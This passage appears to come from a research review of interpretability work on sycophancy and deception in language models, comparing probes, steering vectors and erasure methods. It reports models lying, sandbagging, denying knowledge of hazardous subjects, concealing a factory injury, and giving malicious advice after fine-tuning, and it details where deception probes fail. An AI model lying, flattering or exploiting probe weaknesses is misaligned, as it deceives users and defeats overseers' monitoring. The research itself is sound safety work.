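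A harder test on TruthfulQA questions avoids this difficulty, since the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector raised that rate by 2.9 points and subtracting it lowered the rate by 4.5, while genuine agreement moved by no more than 0.2 points. Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and agreement with misinformation by 0.9. The steering was still selective, but its effects were small. In a multi-turn test, the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, compared with 0.02 of a turn for the genuine-agreement vector. The two vectors differed much less in how many times they made the model reverse its position.

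The separation between sycophantic agreement and praise matters most for this view, because genuine agreement isn't a form of sycophancy. The evidence for this separation is stronger, since praise has its own direction from early layers onwards and the researchers could change it without changing sycophantic agreement. However, they measured praise artificially, by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective and scoring whether the adjective was flattering. Their data also contain only praise of the user or the user's question. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up, found that most excessive praise in practice concerns the quality of what the user has produced. Telling someone that a weak essay is excellent is both flattery and a false judgement, so it may have more in common with sycophantic agreement than "You are fantastic" does.

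Steering with a single "sycophancy vector" can work even if praise and agreement have separate mechanisms, because a vector built from a mixture of the two points partly towards each. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally represented, the mixed vector has a cosine of 0.71 with both, so adding it will promote both.

### Facts and opinions

Agreement itself might divide further. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* tested this with conversations in which a user either makes a false claim or states a strong opinion. The assistant first corrects the claim or takes a neutral position on the opinion, and the user then pushes back with one of ten stock phrases. The researchers recorded whether the model gave in, and trained probes on its activations at the end of the conversation:

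| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC in Gemma-3-12B | AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the probes for factual and opinion sycophancy each worked nearly as well on the other subtype as on their own. The steering vectors for the two subtypes had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each could control the other subtype about as well as its own. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11. Llama's factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, but the opinion vector changed it by only 11, and less consistently. The opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual vector changed it by 19.

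The number of mechanisms may depend on the model. Two models trained by different companies could learn to give in to users in different ways, in which case no single answer would hold for all language models. But the comparison covers only two models, which differ in size as well as training. The researchers controlled for topic, length and the wording of the pushback, but acknowledge that other differences between the factual and opinion conversations probably remain.

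For Llama, a single probe trained on both subtypes detected both with an AUROC of 0.92 (last two rows of the table). A single direction can therefore detect both subtypes despite the poor transfer between them. But this isn't evidence of a common mechanism, because a probe can add together two unrelated features, one for each subtype.

The practical case for separating the subtypes is clearer. One combined vector could reduce Llama's factual sycophancy to 11% and its opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies became unusable. Two vectors with separately adjustable strengths reduced them to 9% and 7%.

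Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguishing agreement out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. They put a Gemma 2 model in 948 situations involving social pressure, using a different system prompt for each motive. A language model that read only the replies identified the motive 57.8% of the time, while linear probes on the activations identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

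Perfect accuracy is weaker evidence when each motive has its own system prompt, because the probe may only be identifying the prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without those prompts, using the situations themselves to suggest the motives, and still got 96.7% accuracy. But the situations must differ in content, and a probe could detect that too. Their causal results point more towards a single mechanism. The three motives shared one dominant direction, with smaller components specific to each, and used largely the same attention heads. Removing the directions specific to a motive changed the model's output less than 7% as much as removing the whole layer did.

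Probes applied to a completed reply may also reveal little about what led the model to write it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tests for a signal just before the model replies to a user's pushback, comparing cases where the model then gives up a correct answer with cases where it keeps it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, a difference-of-means direction initially seemed to work, with AUROCs of up to 0.81 and 0.71 on the examples used to build it. On new questions, the best scores fell to 0.58 and 0.55. The method itself works, since the same procedure detected whether the user had pushed back at all with a score of 1.000.

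These are very small models, and larger ones may have a usable direction. But the result shows that comparing directions can mislead, because two directions that mostly reflect noise will be nearly perpendicular whether or not the behaviours share a mechanism. This is less of a concern for the comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, where each probe worked well on new examples of its own subtype.

Aamir and Bin Adil also compared kinds of pressure. Qwen switched to a wrong answer in 49.7% of cases when asked "Are you sure?" and in 37.7% when the user claimed to be upset. Llama showed the reverse pattern, switching in 37.8% of cases when asked "Are you sure?" and in 52.4% when the user claimed to be upset. This might reflect separate mechanisms for doubt and emotional appeals, or it might equally reflect one mechanism that each model has learned to activate in response to different cues.

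### Distinct activations, one steering direction

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked whether steering can reduce sycophantic agreement without reducing agreement with the truth. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B both sides of each topic, in separate conversations. If a model agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it is following the user. Agreement with one side alone does not show this. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but only 16% of the time with the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference.

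Buchan built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation before the model agreed from the average before it disagreed. On topics where the model had been agreeing with both sides, the vector cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as "the Earth is round", by 14%. Before steering, agreement was similar in the two groups, at 93% and 96%.

The model's activations seemed to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Buchan took the ten main directions of variation in each group and measured how much the resulting subspaces overlapped, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.153, compared with 0.317 when Buchan split the same activations at random. But the steering vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces, with ratios between 0.90 and 0.97. Buchan concludes that the distinction can be read from the model's activations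 but not used to control the model, at least with this kind of vector.

Neither half of this result is strong evidence about how many mechanisms there are. The sycophantic topics were nearly all matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, while the factual ones included vaccines and evolution, so the two subspaces could differ because of their subject matter. Random division doesn't control for this, since it puts every subject in both groups. The steering vector came from all kinds of agreement together, so one would expect it to capture what they have in common.

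A single agreement mechanism could explain why the vector affected agreement with opinions so much more than agreement with facts. When the model has no real view about tea and coffee, only its tendency to agree supports the answer, and steering against that tendency removes the support. When the user says that the Earth is round, what the model has learned about the Earth also supports the answer, and continues to do so after steering. Buchan similarly suggests that factual agreement may rely on more localised computations that are harder to disturb.

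The two kinds of agreement may also be separate in individual attention heads, with the difference lost when the heads' outputs are added together in the residual stream. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* gives this some support. A probe could detect sycophancy in the residual stream, but steering worked best in a small number of middle-layer heads, which attended strongly to the user's expressions of doubt. Buchan proposes steering individual heads to test this. If that reduced agreement about tea and coffee but not about the Earth, the model would have separate mechanisms.

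Changing the prompt had a larger effect than any of these distinctions. The 93% figure came from a prompt that asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with the same opinions 5% of the time. The prompt also strongly affected the side effects of Buchan's steering vector. A weaker dose reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, but only to 97% under the casual one.

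### Probes matched to types of deception

For deception, the main evidence for several mechanisms comes from Natarajan and colleagues. They used the half-finished factual statements described earlier, but varied the pair of honest and dishonest instructions. The dishonest instruction for white lies is to spare people's feelings with a pleasant falsehood, and the one for concealment is to hide how the model knows things or omit relevant context. They used pairs for 16 such types of deception, and added 34 pairs that expressed honesty and dishonesty in different words without targeting any type. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of deception by Gemma-2-9B.

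The probe with the standard instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation sample, reached 0.721. When the researchers picked the best of the 16 types separately for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from the MASK benchmark about facts the model knows, where a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On sandbagging, a probe for concealment raised it from 0.518 to 0.657. The choice of probe made almost no difference on a game in which the prompt tells the model to convince someone of a falsehood, where the standard probe reached 0.984 and the best match 0.985.

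This is weaker evidence that deception is heterogeneous than it first appears. The researchers chose the best probes after seeing how well each one did, so the average of 0.797 is partly luck. The smallest dataset had only 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. At that size, an AUROC of about 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the best of 16 probes will often score well partly by chance.

The improvement on MASK is also less impressive than it looks. Reversing the standard probe's scores would raise its result from 0.374 to 0.626, so the probe did contain a usable signal, though nobody could have known in advance to reverse it. In one example that suggests what went wrong, the prompt asks the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags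 the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly does not. Natarajan and colleagues think the standard probe may respond when honesty conflicts with the model's assigned role.

In the first of two further checks, they chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other. It ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time. The differences between probes are therefore mostly real, even if the 0.797 is somewhat inflated.

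But a probe could reliably score highest on a dataset without detecting the type of deception it is named after. In the second check, the researchers generated new examples of each type, so they knew in advance which probe should score highest. The matching probe was in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe for 12. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, the matching probes scored between 0.989 and 0.999, but many other probes also did well, which is why Natarajan and colleagues suspect a shared signal of intent.

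The probes' scores also suggest fewer than 16 mechanisms. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores to the same replies, with an average correlation of 0.85. The others formed looser groups, except for the probe for counterfeit evidence, which did not belong to any group. Some of the groups make little sense as kinds of deception. For example, white lies and forgery differ greatly in motive and seriousness, but the model's activations apparently do not separate them much.

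Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The wording of the instructions therefore matters a great deal, but different lies may not need different probes, since some instructions might produce better probes for every kind of lie. Establishing heterogeneity would require showing that the best instructions depend on the kind of deception, which the synthetic examples do only in part.

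### Lying about what one knows

A stronger case for a separate mechanism comes from models that deny knowing something. The benchmark Liars' Bench includes questions about hazardous subjects. The model can answer them, but claims not to know the answers when the context makes them look dangerous. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six kinds of probe, all trained on other lies, on such denials by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Five of the six scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at both depths tested, which means they ranked the replies backwards. A probe trained on half of the denials reached about 0.95 on the other half, so the activations did contain a clear signal.

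Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found an equally low score, 0.12, for the benchmark's own probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained in the same way on the model's middle layer ranked the denials well, although it still caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. The failure in Llama therefore depends at least partly on which layer the probe reads.

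How well a direction appears to detect lies also depends on wording. Of the 139 lies Llama told, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest answers with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." In Llama's middle layer, directions built from role-played liars separated these no better than random directions could, because they had been responding mainly to the wording of the reply.

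The researchers then built a direction for whether the model knows the answer to a question. They had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same denial and took the difference between the two groups as the direction. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

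So detecting this kind of lie may take information that the usual deception probes lack. But a model that knows an answer has that knowledge whether it shares the answer or conceals it, so the direction identifies a denial as false only because the reply is already known to be a denial. Like the heads that register a user's error, the direction detects something a model needs in order to lie, but not the decision to lie. Different lies can therefore require different probes even if the same mechanism produces the lies.

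### Spontaneous and instructed deception

Luikham's instructed and spontaneous prompts both give the model a fact. The instructed prompts also tell it to answer honestly, fabricate an answer or omit the fact, while the spontaneous ones give it a reason to hide the fact. In one spontaneous prompt, the model is responsible for a factory's safety records and is told that reporting an injury will lead to heavy fines.

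Probes transferred well in both directions, but better from spontaneous to instructed deception. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous deception itself. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that detects them can easily detect the more obvious ones. The labels may also matter. A language model judged each spontaneous reply by its content, while the instructed replies were labelled according to the prompt, so a probe trained on them might rely on the instruction.

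Transfer from instructed to spontaneous replies was much worse when the probe also had to tell fabrication from omission. After training on instructed replies, it correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although it recognised 99.5% of honest replies. After training on spontaneous replies, it correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. The general distinction between honest and deceptive replies transfers from instructed to spontaneous deception, but the boundary between fabrication and omission does not.

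Luikham's steering vectors also worked across contexts. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more deceptive replies. For the instructed prompts, Luikham subtracted the vectors when the instruction was to deceive and added them when it was to be honest.

| Prompts and type | Before subtracting | Instructed vector subtracted | Spontaneous vector subtracted | Before adding | Instructed vector added | Spontaneous vector added |
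|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instructed, omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Instructed vectors generally had larger effects than spontaneous vectors, the reverse of the pattern for probes. The exception was omission on spontaneous prompts, where the spontaneous vector had the larger effect in both directions.

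The steering vectors that worked best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but a probe at that position barely predicted whether spontaneous deception would follow (AUROC 0.604). Probes on the model's replies detected deception very well, yet steering vectors taken from the same tokens worked less well and sometimes backfired. For example, subtracting the spontaneous fabrication vector taken from the replies raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 20, even though the text remained coherent.

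The directions for the two contexts had cosines of about 0.5 when taken from the replies, but only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission when taken at the last prompt token. Luikham measured these cosines at layer 35 and steered at layers 19 to 32, so they may not describe the steering vectors exactly. But if the vectors were also nearly perpendicular in those layers, two almost unrelated directions could each produce and suppress deception in both contexts. They might trigger one mechanism in separate ways, or act on different mechanisms that lead to the same kind of reply.

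## The view that general and specific directions coexist

Luikham's steering results don't clearly favour either of the previous views, and Ying and colleagues argue that researchers needn't choose between them. According to their *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis*, a model's activations contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in several domains, and some that do so in only one.

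Ying and colleagues proposed this view to settle a dispute about truth probes. Some researchers had found that a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on many other kinds. Others had found nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks, and concluded that models have several distinct notions of truth. Ying and colleagues point out that poor transfer doesn't show that a general direction is missing, because the probe may have failed to find it. Suppose that true and false statements about geography differ in entries 1 and 2 of the activations, and true and false statements about chemistry differ in entries 1 and 3. A probe trained on geography will use entries 1 and 2. If entry 2 varies a great deal among chemistry statements for reasons unrelated to truth, the probe will do badly on chemistry, even though entry 1 alone would have worked for both.

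### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

To test the hypothesis, the researchers built datasets for five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For each of the first four types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true claims and altered them to make false ones, such as that a triangle has four sides or that Captain America's name is Tony Stark. The researchers supply each claim as the model's reply to a user who asks for a fact. The ethical set has about 4,000 examples in which a user describes an action and the reply says whether it is wrong.

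The sycophantic-lying set uses replies that the model wrote itself. Llama-3.3-70B first answers a multiple-choice science question with no hint of what the user thinks. The researchers then ask again, adding a biography of the user, a scientist who states a preferred answer. If the user prefers a different answer and the model switches to it, the reply counts as a lie. In the honest counterpart, the biography and question are the same, but the user prefers the answer that the model had already given, and the model repeats it. The model therefore agrees with the user in both halves of every pair, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when its first answer had been confident or correct.

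In the *expectation-inverted* set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers supply either a true or a false statement. They label the true statements as lies, because the user expects falsehoods. It is debatable whether these are really lies, but the set does separate whether a statement is literally true from whether it meets the user's expectations.

The main probes were logistic regressions on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, using the average activation over the reply. Each scored above 0.95 on its own domain, and the five truth types transferred well to one another, with a probe trained on definitional truths scoring 0.99 on empirical ones. Transfer to role-play, insider trading and sandbagging was more selective. The truth probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. But a single probe trained on all the domains did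 about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them, although a joint probe can also succeed by adding up separate features.

The truth probes scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set, which means that the instruction to be dishonest disrupted the signal they rely on. If they had responded only to literal truth, they would have ranked the set almost perfectly backwards and scored near 0. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

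### Comparing probes by their scores

Ordinary cosines between these probes are close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transfer almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues therefore used the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, which takes into account how the test data vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator contains the variance of each probe's scores, so the fraction is the correlation between the scores the two probes give to the same examples.

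Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and that two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they look like opposites. But the second entry hardly varies, so both probes rank almost every example by the first, and their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98. The researchers estimate that the real activations they studied vary along fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so thousands of nearly constant dimensions can dominate the ordinary cosine.

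For each pair of domains, they compared the probe trained on one with the probe trained on the other. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted the transfer AUROC almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the line is so straight. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two groups, divided by the spread within the groups. If the groups are of equal size and their scores follow bell curves, then

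AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the test domain's own probe also separates the groups very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities rise steeply at first and then level off, so their curves nearly cancel. When s is 0, 1 and 2, the cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92. Each extra 0.1 of cosine thus adds about 0.06 to the AUROC. The relationship held in other models and layers, and even for probes of gender and sentiment, with an R² above 0.93 each time. The ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. With difference-of-means probes as the reference, however, the R² for the Mahalanobis cosine dropped to 0.79.

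I think this cosine describes transfer well but doesn't explain it. Computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone who has those examples can measure transfer directly. The result weakens one common argument for separate mechanisms, which is that the probes are nearly perpendicular, because two such logistic-regression probes can still give almost the same scores. It is less informative about steering vectors, because adding a vector changes the activations along all of its components, including any in dimensions that hardly vary in the data.

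### Removing directions to see what remains

A successful joint probe doesn't show that domain-specific directions also exist. To find both kinds, Ying and colleagues adapted the train-and-project procedure described earlier, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones because the projections have already removed everything along those. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed INLP in *Null It Out* to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy in identifying gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

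The new version, *Stratified INLP*, starts with a probe trained on all domains together. The researchers record its direction, project it out, and repeat until they have five perpendicular general directions. They then do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth together, to remove what only the domains in each group share. Finally, they run INLP on each domain separately and keep four directions for each.

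The first general direction correctly classified between 85% (logical truth) and 100% (insider trading) of examples, and the later general directions also worked well across domains. Most domain-specific directions did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

This is good evidence that the activations contain both broad and narrow signals, but weaker evidence that the narrow ones concern truth. Once the general directions are removed, a probe will fit any other difference that separates the two halves of a dataset. For example, if Gemini altered fictional claims in a different style from logical ones, a "fictional truth" direction could partly track that style.

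One underlying difference can produce several perpendicular INLP directions, so we can't infer the number of variables in the model from the number of directions, either. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same mean activation. Projecting out a probe's direction doesn't always make the means equal. If the two means differ by (3, 1) and the probe uses only the first entry, projecting out its direction leaves a difference of (0, 1), which the next probe can use.

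LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the means in one step while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

LEACE first subtracts the overall mean μ from an activation x. The matrix W then whitens the result, rescaling it so that the data vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the groups' whitened means, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the final result from x removes the information a linear classifier could have used. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that when there are only two groups, such as true and false, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space.

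Ying and colleagues used LEACE to look for directions of intermediate generality. They erased one of the five truth types at a time, trained new probes on the altered activations, and tested them on every domain. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, which the method nearly guarantees. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* qualifies this slightly, noting that a linear score can still have an AUROC above 0.5 when the class means are equal.

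In the other domains, new probes still separated true from false almost perfectly when tested on the domain they were trained on. If two truth types had relied on exactly the same difference in activations, erasing one would have erased the other. When tested on other domains, however, a probe could still work on some but fail completely on others, depending on which type the researchers had erased. They interpret this as different groups of truth types sharing different directions.

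They also fitted a model that assigns a capacity to every possible group of domains, and found the largest capacities in groups of three to six. I wouldn't put much weight on those numbers, because the model assumes that erasing a truth type removes every subspace it belongs to, although LEACE removes only one direction. The model also penalises total capacity, which favours subspaces that serve several domains.

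### Causal tests of general and specific components

The next question is whether the model uses any of these directions. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same kind, such as one person's name with another's, and measured

diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then added one direction at a time at layer 15 and recorded the change. Domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. They were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model was most confident in the correct answer before steering, and minimal where it had favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's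 confidence but did not reliably change its answers.

The effective specific directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the likelihood of the wrong one more. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction might be a blend of specific ones that a probe can use but the model doesn't use itself. That would make it suitable for monitoring but not for steering.

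The general direction could also have performed badly in this test because part of it was irrelevant to the task. All the questions were factual, but the direction came from a mix of factual and sycophantic data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The experiment didn't measure lying or sycophancy, so it can't show that general directions have no role in either. Glover's direction, built from several kinds of scenario, had large effects on concealment.

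The best causal evidence for intermediate generality comes from attention heads. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answered correctly until a user stated a wrong answer. They ran the model with the user's opinion, but replaced one head's output at the last prompt token with that head's output from a run without the opinion. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head had helped the opinion influence the model's answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the outputs of the four most influential early heads cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

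Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the questions were open-ended, when the user disagreed only after the model's first answer, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user merely asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same. Some of the new heads encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. So one set of heads responds to many forms of stated opinion, and a largely different set responds to unspecific doubt. This shows that components that affect behaviour vary in how general they are, although the finding concerns how the model carries a user's opinion rather than how it represents truth.

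### What post-training changes

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model through further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B. Probes trained on the four non-ethical truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both base models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat models, so post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods.

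The score of 0.62 is slightly higher than the 0.55 from the main experiment, perhaps because this comparison used stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a probe from fitting quirks of its training data. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only with the stronger penalty. Even in the base models, a probe scoring 0.74 misses much of the sycophantic lying.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction is highly similar before and after post-training and remains useful for steering, so post-training is unlikely to rearrange everything related to truth. It more likely changes how the model handles the user's opinion, and Chen and colleagues have some evidence for this. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the ten most influential opinion heads were the same in the base and chat models, but their average effect rose from 0.051 to 0.116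 on a scale where 1 fully restores the original answer. The effect of the heads that retrieve answers barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.118. A stronger opinion signal could separate sycophantic replies from other false statements without moving the truth direction, though nobody has tested that link.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. I am doubtful because Llama-3.3-70B shows the separation clearly, yet it switched answers in only 8.5% of their cases and agreed with 3.5% of wrong users in Pandey's test. If the separation does contribute to sycophancy, later training can evidently suppress the behaviour without removing the separation.

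### Why Pandey's results look different

Pandey concluded that sycophancy and lying share a circuit, whereas truth probes in this study could barely detect sycophantic lying. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | The user proposes a wrong answer | The model drops its own answer for the user's |
| Negative examples | The user proposes the right answer | The user prefers the model's own answer, and the model repeats it |
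| Model's reply | May agree or disagree | Agrees with the user in both groups |
| Activations | Last token of the prompt | Average over the reply |
| Layer | 85% of the way through the model (for probes) | 41% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B |
| Main comparison | Attention heads | Probe directions |

The last difference resolves part of the conflict, because two tasks can share attention heads without sharing directions. This reconciles the results on Llama-3.3-70B, where Pandey compared heads but not directions.

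But Pandey also transferred probes in other models, and three of the four scored between 0.83 and 0.85. The difference between heads and directions can't explain why those scores are so much higher than 0.55 or 0.62. Pandey argues that probes trained on the full residual stream pick up features specific to one task, while mean-difference directions keep what the tasks share. However, the probes that transferred well were also logistic regressions on the full residual stream. The mean-difference directions aren't uniformly similar across models. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity was 0.44, only slightly above 0.38, the 95th percentile of results with shuffled labels.

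Pandey attributes the limited overlap between directions in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* to differences in prompt format, and says the new study avoided these differences by using identical templates for both tasks. But one template uses the question "Am I correct?" and the other uses a question about whether a statement is true or false, so prompt format may have influenced the results of both studies.

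The difference in labels can't be the whole explanation. One study marks whether the user was wrong and the other whether the model gave in, but these labels overlap in the sycophantic-lying set. Whenever the model gives in there, the user has contradicted the model's own answer, and in every honest counterpart the user has endorsed it. A probe that detected the user's error would therefore do well on this set. The truth probes do badly, so they aren't detecting such a signal in the replies.

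The choice of cases probably matters more. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of the wrong users in Pandey's prompts, so most of its positive examples come just before the model declines to agree. The probe may partly detect that the model is about to say no, which would also help it tell false statements from true ones. Pandey's vocabulary analysis is consistent with this, since in Gemma one end of the shared direction promotes words such as "none" and "nothing", and the other promotes "yes" and "agreed". Such a signal would be useless in the sycophantic-lying set, where the model always agrees.

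The Qwen3-8B result is evidence against that explanation. The model agreed with every wrong user, so none of its positive examples came before a refusal, yet its probe scored 0.85. The model could still have leaned towards "no" without outputting it, but the result suggests that the probe can detect the error itself.

The token position of the activations could explain the rest. Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the user's opinion reaches the last prompt token from about layer 12, before the model retrieves an answer from layer 17 onwards. The heads that normally retrieve the correct answer then retrieve the user's. A model might therefore register an error at the end of the prompt and still write the user's answer much as it would any other, in which case a truth probe applied to the reply would find little. Chen and colleagues, who include Ying, think that Pandey's heads probably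 reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, which agrees with the earlier interpretation that these heads detect errors. Layer depth may also matter, because in most of the models that Ying and colleagues examined, transfer between truth and sycophancy peaked twice, in the middle layers and again late in the network.

Position and the choice of cases are together probably enough to produce the gap, but neither study varied them separately. The studies also measured probe transfer in different models, so differences between models could be responsible too. Pandey's fourth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.61, which is close to the chat models in the other study. One could test these explanations by giving Pandey's prompts to Llama-3.3-70B, separating the cases where it agrees with a wrong user from those where it corrects one, and applying a truth probe both at the end of the prompt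 and during the reply. If the probe detected the error at the end of the prompt even when the model then agreed, the model would have registered the error and agreed anyway, as Pandey claims. The poor transfer would then only mean that the signal fades before the reply.

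## The view that the common cause is a character or an emotional state

A model could lie, flatter and seek power through different mechanisms and still tend to do all three together, if something earlier in its computation made each more likely. One candidate is the character the model is playing. A model's training text comes from all kinds of people, and the model can more easily predict what a swindler will write next if it represents the writer as a swindler. Post-training then teaches the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. If a prompt or further training made that character more like a swindler, everything swindlers do could become more likely at once. Another candidate is the model's representation of an emotion, because its training text shows desperate people doing things that calm people don't.

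On this view, a change of character or emotional state raises or lowers deception and sycophancy together, even if the two behaviours share no attention heads or directions. A character variable with this effect would count as a shared mechanism, but only for the first step, and the later steps that produce a lie or a compliment could still differ. Low cosine similarity between the directions for the two behaviours is therefore not evidence against the view, but a character or emotion variable that raised deception while lowering sycophancy would be.

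### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. The effect mostly disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of person who writes such code, as well as how to write it.

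Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. To see what had changed inside the model, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

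h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

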